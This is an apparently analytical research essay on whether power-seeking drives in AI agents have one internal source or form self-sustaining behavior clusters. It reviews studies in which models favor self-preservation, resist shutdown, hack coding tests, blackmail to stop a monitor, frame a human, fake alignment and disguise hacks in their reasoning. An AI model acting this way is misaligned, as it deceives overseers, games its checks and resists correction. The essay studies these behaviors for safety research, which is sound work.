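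In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this bias without asking models about survival. They showed 23 models test scores for an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the replacement. Thirteen of the models favored themselves in both roles in more than 40 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4.

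An added control used a neutral judge with no stake in the decision. The judge generally made the same choices as the model did in the role of the replacement, so most of the bias came from the role of the installed system. This rules out random error but not role-play, because a model that faithfully plays its role would also defend the installed system only when speaking as that system. A better control would assign the role of an employee who is loyal to the installed system but would lose nothing if it were replaced.

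The result also fits the convergence argument poorly. A system that aims to serve the company should accept a better replacement, because its own survival is useful only for that aim. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the installed model reduced the bias, from 76.6 to 67.9 percent in one Qwen model. That could reflect Bostrom's point that the survival of a goal matters more than the survival of a program, or the role may just have implied less rivalry.

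In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a safe action that might lead to their shutdown and a harmful one that would preserve them. Stressing the importance of the mission raised the rate of harmful choices from 8.2 to 46.4 percent in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 9.9 percent in a Llama model. The added text also told the model that shutdown would make it a "useless entity", which is a separate reason to avoid shutdown, so these increases don't establish that a more important goal by itself strengthens self-preservation.

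### What should suppressing one subgoal do?

Suppose researchers suppress an agent's shutdown resistance. By the earlier prediction about blocking one behavior, its resource acquisition should stay the same if both behaviors come from a single source, and fall if they are part of a network in which behaviors sustain each other.

Planning complicates the prediction. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it keeps running, with probability $s$, and has enough computing time, with probability $r$. If the two are independent, its chance of success is $sr$. Renting more time raises $r$ from 0.6 to 0.9. When $s$ is 0.9, the extra time adds 0.27 to the chance of success. If the agent stops resisting shutdown and $s$ falls to 0.3, the extra time adds only 0.09, which may not be worth the cost. The agent would then rent less, even though both behaviors serve the same final goal.

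A system could also rent more computing time if that would let it finish before the shutdown. Omohundro expects advanced systems to look for such alternatives. For example, a system averse to modifying its own code might build another agent to do what it cannot.

Researchers could distinguish planning from learned links by threatening a shutdown and then canceling it, so that the agent's prospects are the same whether or not it was willing to resist. The table shows what should happen to resource acquisition after researchers suppress shutdown resistance.

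| Account | Shutdown still ahead | Operator cancels the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One final goal plus planning | Falls or rises, depending on what the resources can do | Stays the same |
| One internal source without planning | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Learned links between subgoals | Falls | Falls |

A model may infer from its earlier compliance that it has a milder character, which would make the second row look like the third. Researchers would therefore have to hold its persona fixed as well. Links that work through the environment would show up only in much longer runs.

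Parts of this experiment have been done. *Survive at All Costs* extracted a self-preservation direction from three small models and steered against it, which reduced harmful self-preserving choices. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training in the opposite direction, toward self-preservation. In one test, a fine-tuned model working on a university help desk kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, although the user had asked only for a short incident note.

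The steering experiment comes closest to a suppression test, but its main results cover only the choice between self-preservation and safety. A suppression test would also need to give the same models tasks in which they could acquire money or computing time without facing shutdown. Even if steering reduced that behavior too, the steering direction might represent a common cause of both behaviors, and suppressing a common cause would produce the same result as breaking a link between them.

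## Does reinforcement learning bind behaviors into lasting clusters?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen two behaviors together when the reward depends on both, but neither behavior necessarily depends on the other after training. Most of the evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training a model to hack coding tests can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. How far the change spreads depends on how the training prompt describes the hacking, which suggests that the behaviors share something beyond being rewarded together.

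### How a policy gradient assigns credit

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its next action, and an episode is one complete attempt at a task. The algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the reward for the episode, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $s_t$ is everything the model has seen up to that point. Each term in the sum is the weight change that would make one action more likely, and the same $R$ multiplies every term. If the hypothetical agent finishes a task after renting a spare server and writing a cheerful log entry, training makes the useful work, the renting and the cheerfulness all more likely.

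GRPO, the method Hunter and colleagues used, compares several answers to the same question. It replaces $R$ with each answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes everything in an above-average answer more likely and everything in a below-average answer less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the weights don't change.

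This crude way of assigning credit works because irrelevant actions occur as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out over many episodes.

### Two behaviors with separate parameters

Suppose a model can show two behaviors, A and B, in each episode. It shows them independently, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and a separate parameter controls each one. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 when it doesn't. If B's parameter is $b$ and $p_B=1/(1+e^{-b})$, the expected push on $b$ is

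$$\mathbb{E}[R\,(x_B-p_B)]$$

If developers reward only A, then $R=x_A$. Because A and B are independent, the average push on B is $p_A$ times the average of $x_B-p_B$, which is zero. Rewarded episodes that contain B make it more likely, those without B make it less likely, and the two effects cancel.

The pushes on B balance only on average. With both probabilities at 0.5, the average push over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.035, so B could drift by chance. But the direction of the drift would vary between training runs, so chance alone would not consistently produce the same cluster.

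If the reward requires both behaviors, then $R=x_Ax_B$ and the push becomes

$$p_A\,p_B(1-p_B)$$

With $p_B=0.5$, this is 0.025 when $p_A=0.1$ and 0.225 when $p_A=0.9$. The model learns B nine times as fast when A is already common, because B is rarely rewarded unless A is also present. The same holds for A, so each behavior speeds up the learning of the other. For the hypothetical agent, A might be obtaining administrator rights and B renting computing time, on tasks that give a reward only when the agent does both.

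### Support during learning and support afterwards

Because the reward links the two behaviors, they support each other while the model learns them, which resembles mutualism. Once training stops, $b$ is fixed, so if a researcher then removes A, the model shows B exactly as often as before. If some companies reward the combination and others don't, A and B will still correlate across models, but only because of how the companies trained them.

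Even continued training doesn't make B depend on A in this example. If A disappears, the push on B falls to zero, so B stops growing but does not shrink. To make B shrink, the behavior has to cost something. Suppose each behavior reduces the reward by $c$ whenever it occurs, perhaps because it wastes time. The push on $b$ is then

$$(p_A-c)\,p_B(1-p_B)$$

With $c=0.2$ and $p_B=0.5$, the push is 0.175 when $p_A=0.9$ and −0.025 when $p_A=0.1$. Each behavior now grows only while the other occurs more than 20 percent of the time. If a researcher suppresses both below that level and then stops intervening, neither comes back, as in a network with strong links. This is a self-sustaining cluster, but it lasts only while developers keep training with that reward.

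### What could carry the link forward

A link could outlast the reward in at least three ways. The behaviors may share parameters, so that training one changes the other. One behavior may create the context for the other within a run. Or developers may keep training models on earlier models' outputs and so pass on any habits those outputs contain. The table shows what should happen to B in each case when A is lost.

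| What links A and B | Block A, weights frozen | Train A away |
|---|---|---|
| **Only a past reward for both** | B unchanged | B unchanged |
| **Shared parameters** | B unchanged | B falls |
| **A sets up the context for B** | B falls within the run | B falls |
| **Training on outputs chosen for A** | B unchanged | B may fade over later rounds |

There is good evidence for shared parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computing. For one, they replaced 5 percent of the training data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On a test with impossible coding problems, it scored 0.400 for avoiding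 reward hacks, against 0.136 for the other model.

Conversations about medication contain no coding tests to hack, so training on the health data could not have directly rewarded honest coding. The weights that training changed must also affect coding, but they do not necessarily form a single source of good conduct. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107.

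There is much less evidence that one behavior leads to another. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden file that contained the answer. Once a model had read the file, it almost always read it again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but a model that remembers where the answers are has an obvious reason to return, and the result concerns only one behavior repeating itself.

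Roth and colleagues also published hack rates for 12 models. Across those models, the rate of reading hidden solutions had a correlation of only 0.01 with the rate of exploiting planted bugs. With so few models, the standard error is about 0.3, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Still, "reward hacking" may be another name that covers several separate tendencies.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest example of habits passing through training data. It traces why OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for it favored answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality,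 yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

Some of these answers then became fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarding outputs that show a habit makes the habit more common, and training on those outputs makes it more common still. OpenAI had not yet removed the faulty reward when GPT-5.5 began training, so the increase doesn't show that the loop could continue without the reward. For a similar loop to reinforce the agent's behaviors, developers would have to select successful runs as training data without noticing the power grabs in them.

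### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

In 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported the best-known case of spread from reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding environments that were open to cheating and that Anthropic had used in production. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to hack the tests, then pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

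*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and others, found a similar spread with supervised fine-tuning. The training examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of harmless tasks. This training used no reward, so the effect does not require a policy gradient's way of assigning credit.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the reinforcement learning result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt described how to cheat by exiting the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. They trained the model with GRPO in five runs.

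The misalignment score combines ten measures. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor that would detect misaligned thoughts. In another, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager breaks the rules, which gives it a reason to frame someone. The score rose as the models began to hack, but it did not rise in models that never learned to hack.

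The training episodes contained only code. No model could blackmail anyone in them, so training never reinforced blackmail, either alone or together with hacking. The increase in blackmail must therefore have come from something it shares with hacking.

In a related set of runs, misalignment stayed level after the models had learned to hack nearly every time. By then, every answer to a given question earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost stopped changing the weights. The steady misalignment therefore does not show that the traits form a self-sustaining cluster, because a model whose weights barely change will keep its traits whether or not they support one another.

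### Calling the same hacks acceptable

The most informative result came when Jose and Stastny repeated the training with a statement added to the prompt that hacking counted as aligned behavior in this setting. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and others had found this method, called inoculation prompting, to be the most reliable remedy they tried.

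If behaviors became linked only because they earned reward together, the added sentence should have made little difference, because the models earned the same reward for the same kinds of hacks. The sentence changed what a hack implies about the model's character, so the result fits the persona explanation better.

A model can learn just one of two behaviors even when both appear in every training example. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added a statement to the training prompts that the model always spoke Spanish, it still learned to use capitals but answered in English once the statement was removed.

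Tan and colleagues suggest that such a prompt makes the behavior less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. In the two-behavior model, a training example containing B produces a push of $1-p_B$ on B's parameter. If a prompt raises $p_B$ from 0.1 to 0.98, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.02. This explanation doesn't require the trained model to infer anything about its own character.

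Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, got a similar effect without any explanatory text. They trained a small set of added weights to produce the bad trait, kept them in place and frozen while the model learned its task, then discarded them. So inoculation can work by reducing the pressure to learn a trait, and its success alone does not prove that the model inferred a character.

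But the meaning of the prompt does matter. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that described the flaw in the code reduced misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention the flaw did not. "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation against writing in capitals only after they taught the model that a character called Alice writes that way.

Jose and Stastny found that the text a model was trained on can also determine which traits spread. They trained Llama on invented documents saying that AI systems that hack tests prefer to judge actions by their consequences. When the model then learned to hack tests, it judged actions this way much more often. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. The reward did not depend on ethical judgments in either case, so the link between hacking and these judgments came from the documents.

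But documents that presented hacking as acceptable did not protect the model. It described hacking favorably, even when challenged, and still became more misaligned after learning to hack (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had not been given the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than they can remove an old one. The result is a problem for a simple persona account, because a model that really believed hacking was acceptable should not have inferred a bad character from its own hacking. Jose and Stastny also note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting itself.

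### Does reframing only hide the misalignment?

A model might also learn to misbehave only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and warn that researchers can mistake this for real prevention. Training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. In an extreme example from *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. Researchers can't use such models to test whether hacking spreads to other behaviors, because the hacking itself did not persist without the prompt.

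Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment often returns when test questions resemble the training prompts. This qualifies the earlier control experiment, in which models had seemed safe after training on data where users asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on that data became significantly misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. After inoculation, a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring out misalignment even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning.

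Hidden misalignment is probably not the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models, and that placebo prompts reduced it less. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If the trait were purely conditional on that prompt, it should have returned in full.

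The persona account also predicts that hacking despite a ban should spread further to other behaviors than hacking with no instructions either way, because it is stronger evidence of bad character. Researchers could test this on existing models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models under prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them. The bans delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised what they were doing. One model could still identify the tricks as hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

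### Stopping one reward and watching the rest

To find a self-sustaining cluster, researchers would need to stop rewarding one behavior and measure the others over time. They could make several copies of a model that shows all four of the agent's behaviors, then stop rewarding power-seeking in one copy and keep rewarding it in another. They would not reward the other three behaviors in either copy, since that reward might sustain them. If the three faded faster in the first copy and recovered when power-seeking returned, they would seem to depend on it.

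Training power-seeking away may also change weights that the other behaviors use, so researchers would have to hold any suspected shared source fixed. They would also have to block power-seeking in a copy with frozen weights to find out whether it supports the other behaviors within a run.

Beigi, Jin and Huang came closest to this design in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained a Qwen coding model on tests with three known flaws. By step 180, the model hacked 40 percent of the time. They then copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward.

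In each of three copies, they repaired two of the flaws and left the third. The remaining hack became more common, reaching rates of 49 to 61 percent after 60 more steps. If the hacks had supported one another, removing two should have made the third less common. But a program needs only one of the hacks to pass, so they were unlikely to support one another in the first place. The result fits a general tendency to exploit any flaw that still earns reward.

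Another copy earned reward only for correct programs. Its hacking fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. Beigi and colleagues also asked each copy about a fixed set of hacked programs, and scored how often it recognized that a program was wrong, that the flawed tests would accept it, and why. This score barely changed, going from 0.74 to about 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

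The knowledge could persist without the behavior. A reward for correct programs penalizes using a hack but not knowing about one, so the policy gradient would have done little to remove the knowledge. The fast return is therefore evidence of a lasting ability, not of behaviors that revive one another.

The two-behavior model does not predict what happened to the copy that received random rewards. Those rewards should, on average, push nothing up or down, yet the copy's hacking fell to between 4 and 7 percent, and its knowledge score fell to about 0.15 within 70 steps. Random updates may wear away recently learned behavior even when they favor no direction. A test for a self-sustaining cluster would need a copy like this one for comparison, because behaviors could fade together just from further training.

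The comparison of copies covers hacking and knowledge of hacks, but not wider misconduct. Beigi and colleagues did measure misaligned answers to Betley's questions at checkpoints during training, and these answers closely followed the knowledge score (a rank correlation of 0.87). But both rose during training, so they could correlate without any link between them. Asking the same questions of the copy that had stopped hacking would be more informative. If its answers stayed misaligned, the wider misconduct would not depend on continued hacking.

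A behavior that fades may also return in a different form. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model with access to its own tests first rewrote them badly and gained little. It then tried honest solutions, and when those failed, it went back to rewriting the tests with a new strategy. Measuring only during the honest phase would have suggested that the rewriting had stopped for good.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the timing. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard misalignment questions and still give misaligned answers when asked to respond in the form of Python strings. If researchers stopped rewarding power-seeking and the other behaviors faded, they would have to test prompts like those from the original training before concluding that the cluster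 no longer existed.

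## Does a drive need a single internal source?

A drive probably does not need a single internal source. It has to keep a system working toward an outcome when circumstances change, and several mechanisms could do that together. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that one or more mechanisms keep together. This idea lies between the common-cause and cluster accounts. It requires more than correlation, because if mechanisms keep behaviors together, the behaviors should start occurring together again after a disturbance.

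### From species to mental disorders

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the idea from the late 1980s, with biological species as a main example. Tigers typically have stripes and four legs, but an albino tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Species also seem to lack a hidden essence like water's molecular structure, but certain mechanisms keep their properties together. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, quotes Boyd's list, which includes interbreeding within a population, isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures and limits on how bodies can develop. For Boyd, both the properties and the mechanisms define the species.

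Hilary Kornblith, an early supporter, described the properties as maintaining and reinforcing each other, which is a network. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the popular version of the theory differs from Boyd's own. Boyd's definition requires only that some mechanism make the properties occur together, so a single common cause would also qualify.

Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, applied the idea to mental illness. In their view, mechanisms at several levels reinforce one another and produce a disorder's typical symptoms, so some patients are central cases and others marginal ones, as with members of a species. They preferred this account to three alternatives. The first is that a disorder has an essence, as a disease caused by a single gene does, but most mental disorders have many causes and vague boundaries. The second is that a disorder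 is a product of culture, but this overlooks bodily mechanisms that may underlie the same disorder in different cultures. The third is that a disorder is a category that clinicians find useful, whatever its causes.

### What could hold the agent's behaviors together?

On this view, the hypothetical agent has a drive for power if it shows most of the four behaviors and some mechanism makes them occur together. An agent that never guards its goals could still be a marginal case of such a drive. The table lists four possible mechanisms.

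| Mechanism | Where it acts | What it could restore | What it could not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared representation** | Inside a model, at every step | A behavior that an instruction had suppressed | Its own setting, after someone edits it |
| **Pressure from pretraining** | On the weights, while training on human text continues | The combination of traits usual in that text | Anything in a model whose training has ended |
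| **Consistency with earlier text** | Within one conversation | A character, after a brief lapse | The original character, after a long lapse |
| **Selection by developers** | Across successive models | The combination among released models | The behavior of any one model |

Several of these causes could operate at once. Human text might first link the behaviors, a shared representation might then produce them together, and each conversation might reinforce whichever character had already appeared in it.

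Consistency with earlier text can also work against the original character, because a long lapse becomes part of the text that the model matches. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, moved steadily away from its usual assistant character, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping its activations to keep them within a safe range along the Assistant Axis reduced the problem. The cap works much like a thermostat, but researchers had to add it because the model's own tendencies did not bring the assistant character back.

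### Coming together again after a disturbance

Suppose all four behaviors have a level of 1. A researcher pushes power-seeking down to 0 and then stops pushing. A simple equation for what happens next is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a(\bar{x}-x_i)+c(1-x_i)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the four behaviors. The number $a$ measures how strongly the behaviors pull one another toward their average, and $c$ measures how strongly each one returns to its usual level independently of the others.

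If $a$ and $c$ are both zero, power-seeking stays at 0 and the others stay at 1, so nothing was keeping the behaviors together even though they had occurred together. If only $a$ is positive, all four settle at 0.75. If only $c$ is positive, power-seeking returns to 1 and the others stay at 1. Either four separate stabilizers or one shared source that the researcher had left untouched would produce this result. If both are positive, with $a$ three times as large as $c$, the other three behaviors dip to 0.88 before all four return to 1.

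If power-seeking returns after a researcher disturbs it, something is restoring it. If the other behaviors dip in the meantime, that suggests the behaviors affect one another. If they don't dip, the researcher should next disturb the suspected shared source. While a model's weights are fixed, a behavior can recover only within a conversation. If the disturbance changed the weights, recovery requires further training.

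Two apparent returns do not meet this standard. In one, Nadaf found the persona structure again after editing a model's weights, but it had probably never gone away.

Qwen3.5-9B's drift toward its base version is a better candidate. It still matched the direction of the base version (a correlation of 0.72) after Hunter and colleagues allowed for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Training on answers that targeted no particular trait also moved the model toward its base version, though less consistently (0.43).

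But this movement happened during new training, which was a disturbance too, and it could have happened because what post-training adds is fragile. The correlations also describe a profile of 24 traits, so they do not show that any particular group of traits separated and rejoined. A better experiment would reduce one of the agent's behaviors in a base model, continue pretraining on ordinary text, and check whether that behavior rejoined the others. The control would be an undisturbed copy given the same extra training.

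### General intelligence as a cluster

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, October 2025) proposes that general intelligence in AI is a homeostatic property cluster. It responds to a test by Hendrycks and others that scores an AI system once in ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth 10 percent of the total. Reynolds objects that a system can score well in one session and forget everything by the next. In people, some mechanisms compensate when an ability weakens. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress can direct attention more carefully or rely on long-term knowledge. On this account, a generally intelligent system would need both the abilities and compensating mechanisms like these.

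Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that support the rest. The weights combine each ability's loading on the general factor in people with assumptions about which abilities depend on which. These loadings are doubtful evidence about causes, as Reynolds acknowledges and as the simulations of mutualism showed. The example weights also fit the argument poorly. Reynolds considers long-term storage essential but gives it only 7 percent, so a system that can't store anything loses fewer points than it would under equal weights.

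Reynolds also proposes three measures of stability. One checks whether a system remembers what it learned in earlier sessions, and another whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. The third, the profile stability index, compares scores across the ten areas before and after a change in testing conditions, such as a delay or the loss of outside tools:

$$\text{pCSI}=\frac{1+\bar{r}}{2}$$

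Here $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between the original profile and the profiles under changed conditions. An index of 1 means the system's strengths and weaknesses kept the same pattern. But correlation ignores the overall level, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still get a 1. The index also measures only resistance to a disturbance while it lasts. Researchers could adapt it to measure recovery by restoring the original conditions and testing again.

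Reynolds limits the proposal to what a single system can sustain and treats schools and culture as background. The same limit is useful for drives because developers select across a company's models, not within any one of them.

### Which mechanisms count?

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Carl Craver objects to defining kinds by their mechanisms. Someone has to decide which mechanisms matter, when two of them are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins, and Craver argues that these decisions partly depend on human conventions. The definition may also be circular, as Slater illustrates with liver cells. Two people's liver cells are the same kind of cell, although each liver has its own mechanisms. Those mechanisms must therefore be of the same type, but deciding which mechanisms share a type is again a question about kinds.

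AI researchers face the same choice. Models trained on bad medical advice may misbehave in similar ways to models trained on insecure code, even though the directions associated with their misbehavior are far apart. Researchers might treat these as one mechanism when forecasting harmful answers, but they might have to treat them as two when trying to remove the cause.

The answer depends on the researchers' purpose, but it is not arbitrary. If they care about repair, an experiment can show whether the same edit fixes both models. Craver evidently did not consider the problem fatal, since in a paper published a year later he, Kendler and Zachar called the mechanistic view the best current answer for mental disorders.

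### Stability without a mechanism

Slater objects that a cluster can be stable even if no mechanism maintains it. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but do not interbreed. They inherited their similarities from common ancestors, and the similarities may last simply because little has disturbed them. Slater borrows Francis Crick's phrase "frozen accidents" for cases like this.

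A mechanism doesn't guarantee stability either. Slater imagines a guest room with a thermostat that sometimes shorts out. A robot could switch it back on, but then the room's temperature would depend on the robot's reliability. A cap on a model's activations has the same weakness, since it works only while developers leave it in place.

Slater therefore defines a kind by the stability of its cluster of properties, whatever produces it. The relevant stability is "cliquish", meaning that some of the properties should reliably indicate the rest. For example, if five friends usually go out together, seeing three of them at the mall is good evidence that the other two are there, even if the group soon leaves. This differs from the stability of an individual, which might keep all its properties for years without their being good evidence about anything else.

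The agent's behaviors can illustrate this. If every pair correlates at 0.49, an agent that is one standard deviation above average on $k$ of them has an expected level on each of the others of

$$\frac{0.49k}{1+0.49(k-1)}$$

This gives 0.49 after one test, 0.66 after two and 0.74 after three. The forecast is the same whether the correlations come from a shared source, a network or the way companies train their models.

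Slater's account fits a deployed language model rather well, because the model's weights are frozen and its traits can stay together for years without anything maintaining them. But one trait reliably predicts another only while the correlation between them lasts, and developers often retrain their models. To predict whether training away shutdown resistance will also reduce resource acquisition, they need to know why the two go together. Slater allows each science to decide how much stability it needs, so stable correlations may be enough for a tester comparing finished models.

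### Does the middle position predict anything?

The homeostatic cluster account, the middle position, can seem too broad. It allows either a shared source or mutual support to hold behaviors together, so almost any result that favors either rival account also supports it. It is more likely to be true than either rival mainly because it claims less.

The homeostatic cluster theory does exclude some possibilities, such as a score that adds up four unrelated behaviors, or a frozen accident. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) even criticize it in *Scientific kinds* for leaving out many kinds that scientists use. But the claim that some mechanism keeps these behaviors together is too vague to guide a repair. It becomes useful when researchers name the mechanism and predict what will happen without it. For example, if consistency with earlier text maintains the agent's behaviors, they should weaken in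 a new conversation. If a shared representation maintains them, a new conversation should make little difference.

### A drive that no character has

The router that Marks and colleagues describe could give a system a drive that none of its characters has. If developers train an assistant to keep users engaged, the router might keep a character while the user is interested and switch to another when interest fades.

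A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model can play a comedian, a confidant or a debater, and each suits a different third of users. After each turn, a user stays with probability 0.9 if the character suits them and 0.6 if it doesn't. With one fixed character, a conversation lasts an average of 10 turns for users it suits and 2.5 for the rest, or 5 turns overall. If a router instead starts with a random character and switches after any turn that shows the character doesn't suit the user, the average rises to 7.4 turns. If researchers then remove the comedian, the router uses the other two, and the average falls only to 6.5.

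The system keeps pursuing the same outcome when one method is unavailable, as a drive should. Marks and colleagues expect such a drive to be limited. The router would be much simpler than the characters and might not work in situations unlike those in training, and the model would still behave like some character at every moment.

The example shows that a drive need not belong to a character, but the router is still a single internal source. Suppose instead that there is no router, and each character tends on its own to give way to another when the user loses interest. If the switches follow the same rule, the conversations will be just as long. Researchers who saw only the conversations could not tell whether the model had one router or three separate habits of giving way. They could find out by disabling the suspected router, or by disabling one character's habit and checking whether the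 other two still gave way.

Unlike a homeostatic property cluster, which keeps certain traits together, the router keeps an outcome steady by changing the model's traits. A drive can therefore persist while the behaviors that serve it change completely.

### The case for requiring one source

One argument for requiring a single source is that a drive should explain behavior. A developer who asks why an agent disabled a stop script learns little from hearing that it tends to do such things. If a standing preference to keep running produced that action and several others, naming the preference would explain them and give the developer something to change.

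Flexibility is a better argument for a single internal source. An agent with a drive finds another method when one fails, so something must connect the failure of one behavior to the start of another. A single representation of the desired outcome would be a simple way to make that connection. Unrelated habits apparently would not make it, because the failure of one would have no effect on the others.

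Separate mechanisms can still compensate for one another if they respond to the same conditions. Suppose Slater's guest room has two heaters, each with its own thermostat set to 20 degrees. It is 0 degrees outside. Each heater supplies 4.5 units of heat for every degree the room is below 20, and the room loses one unit for every degree it is above 0. With $n$ heaters running, the temperature settles where

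$$T=4.5n(20-T)$$

With both heaters on, the room stays at 18 degrees and each heater supplies 9 units of heat. If one breaks, the room cools to 16.4 degrees and the other compensates by supplying 16.4 units, even though the two share no controls. Both heaters respond to a common cause, the room's temperature, but it is outside them and is what they regulate.

An agent could work the same way. When a task seems likely to fail, one mechanism might rent computing time and a separate one might disable stop scripts. If developers suppressed the renting, the risk of failure would rise, making the agent more likely to disable a script. Training that rewarded finished tasks could have produced both mechanisms without giving them a shared representation.

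This reply is limited because separate mechanisms can only substitute methods they already have. If the agent also invented a new method, such as persuading a colleague to run a copy of it, a representation of the outcome combined with general planning would explain its behavior much better than two old habits would. The more varied and unfamiliar an agent's substitutes are, the stronger the case that they share a source.

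### The case against requiring one source

The number of sources also depends on how researchers divide a network. The ten features that control misalignment in GPT-4o could be ten causes or parts of one. If a drive required exactly one source, the researchers' choice of method could determine whether a system had a drive, even if its behavior and weights stayed the same. A definition based on how the system responds to obstacles avoids this problem.

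A drive defined this way can still explain behavior in a testable way. If an agent disabled a script because of a drive to finish its task, it would have left the script alone if the task had been complete, and it would have looked for another method if the script had been locked. These claims explain less than a full account of the mechanism would, but they distinguish a drive from a habit or an instruction.

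A single source is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about a drive than as part of its definition. The hypothesis matters most when developers try to remove the drive. If they assumed the agent with two mechanisms had only one source, they might stop it from renting computing time and conclude from a resource test that the drive was gone, even though the agent had become more likely to disable the stop script.
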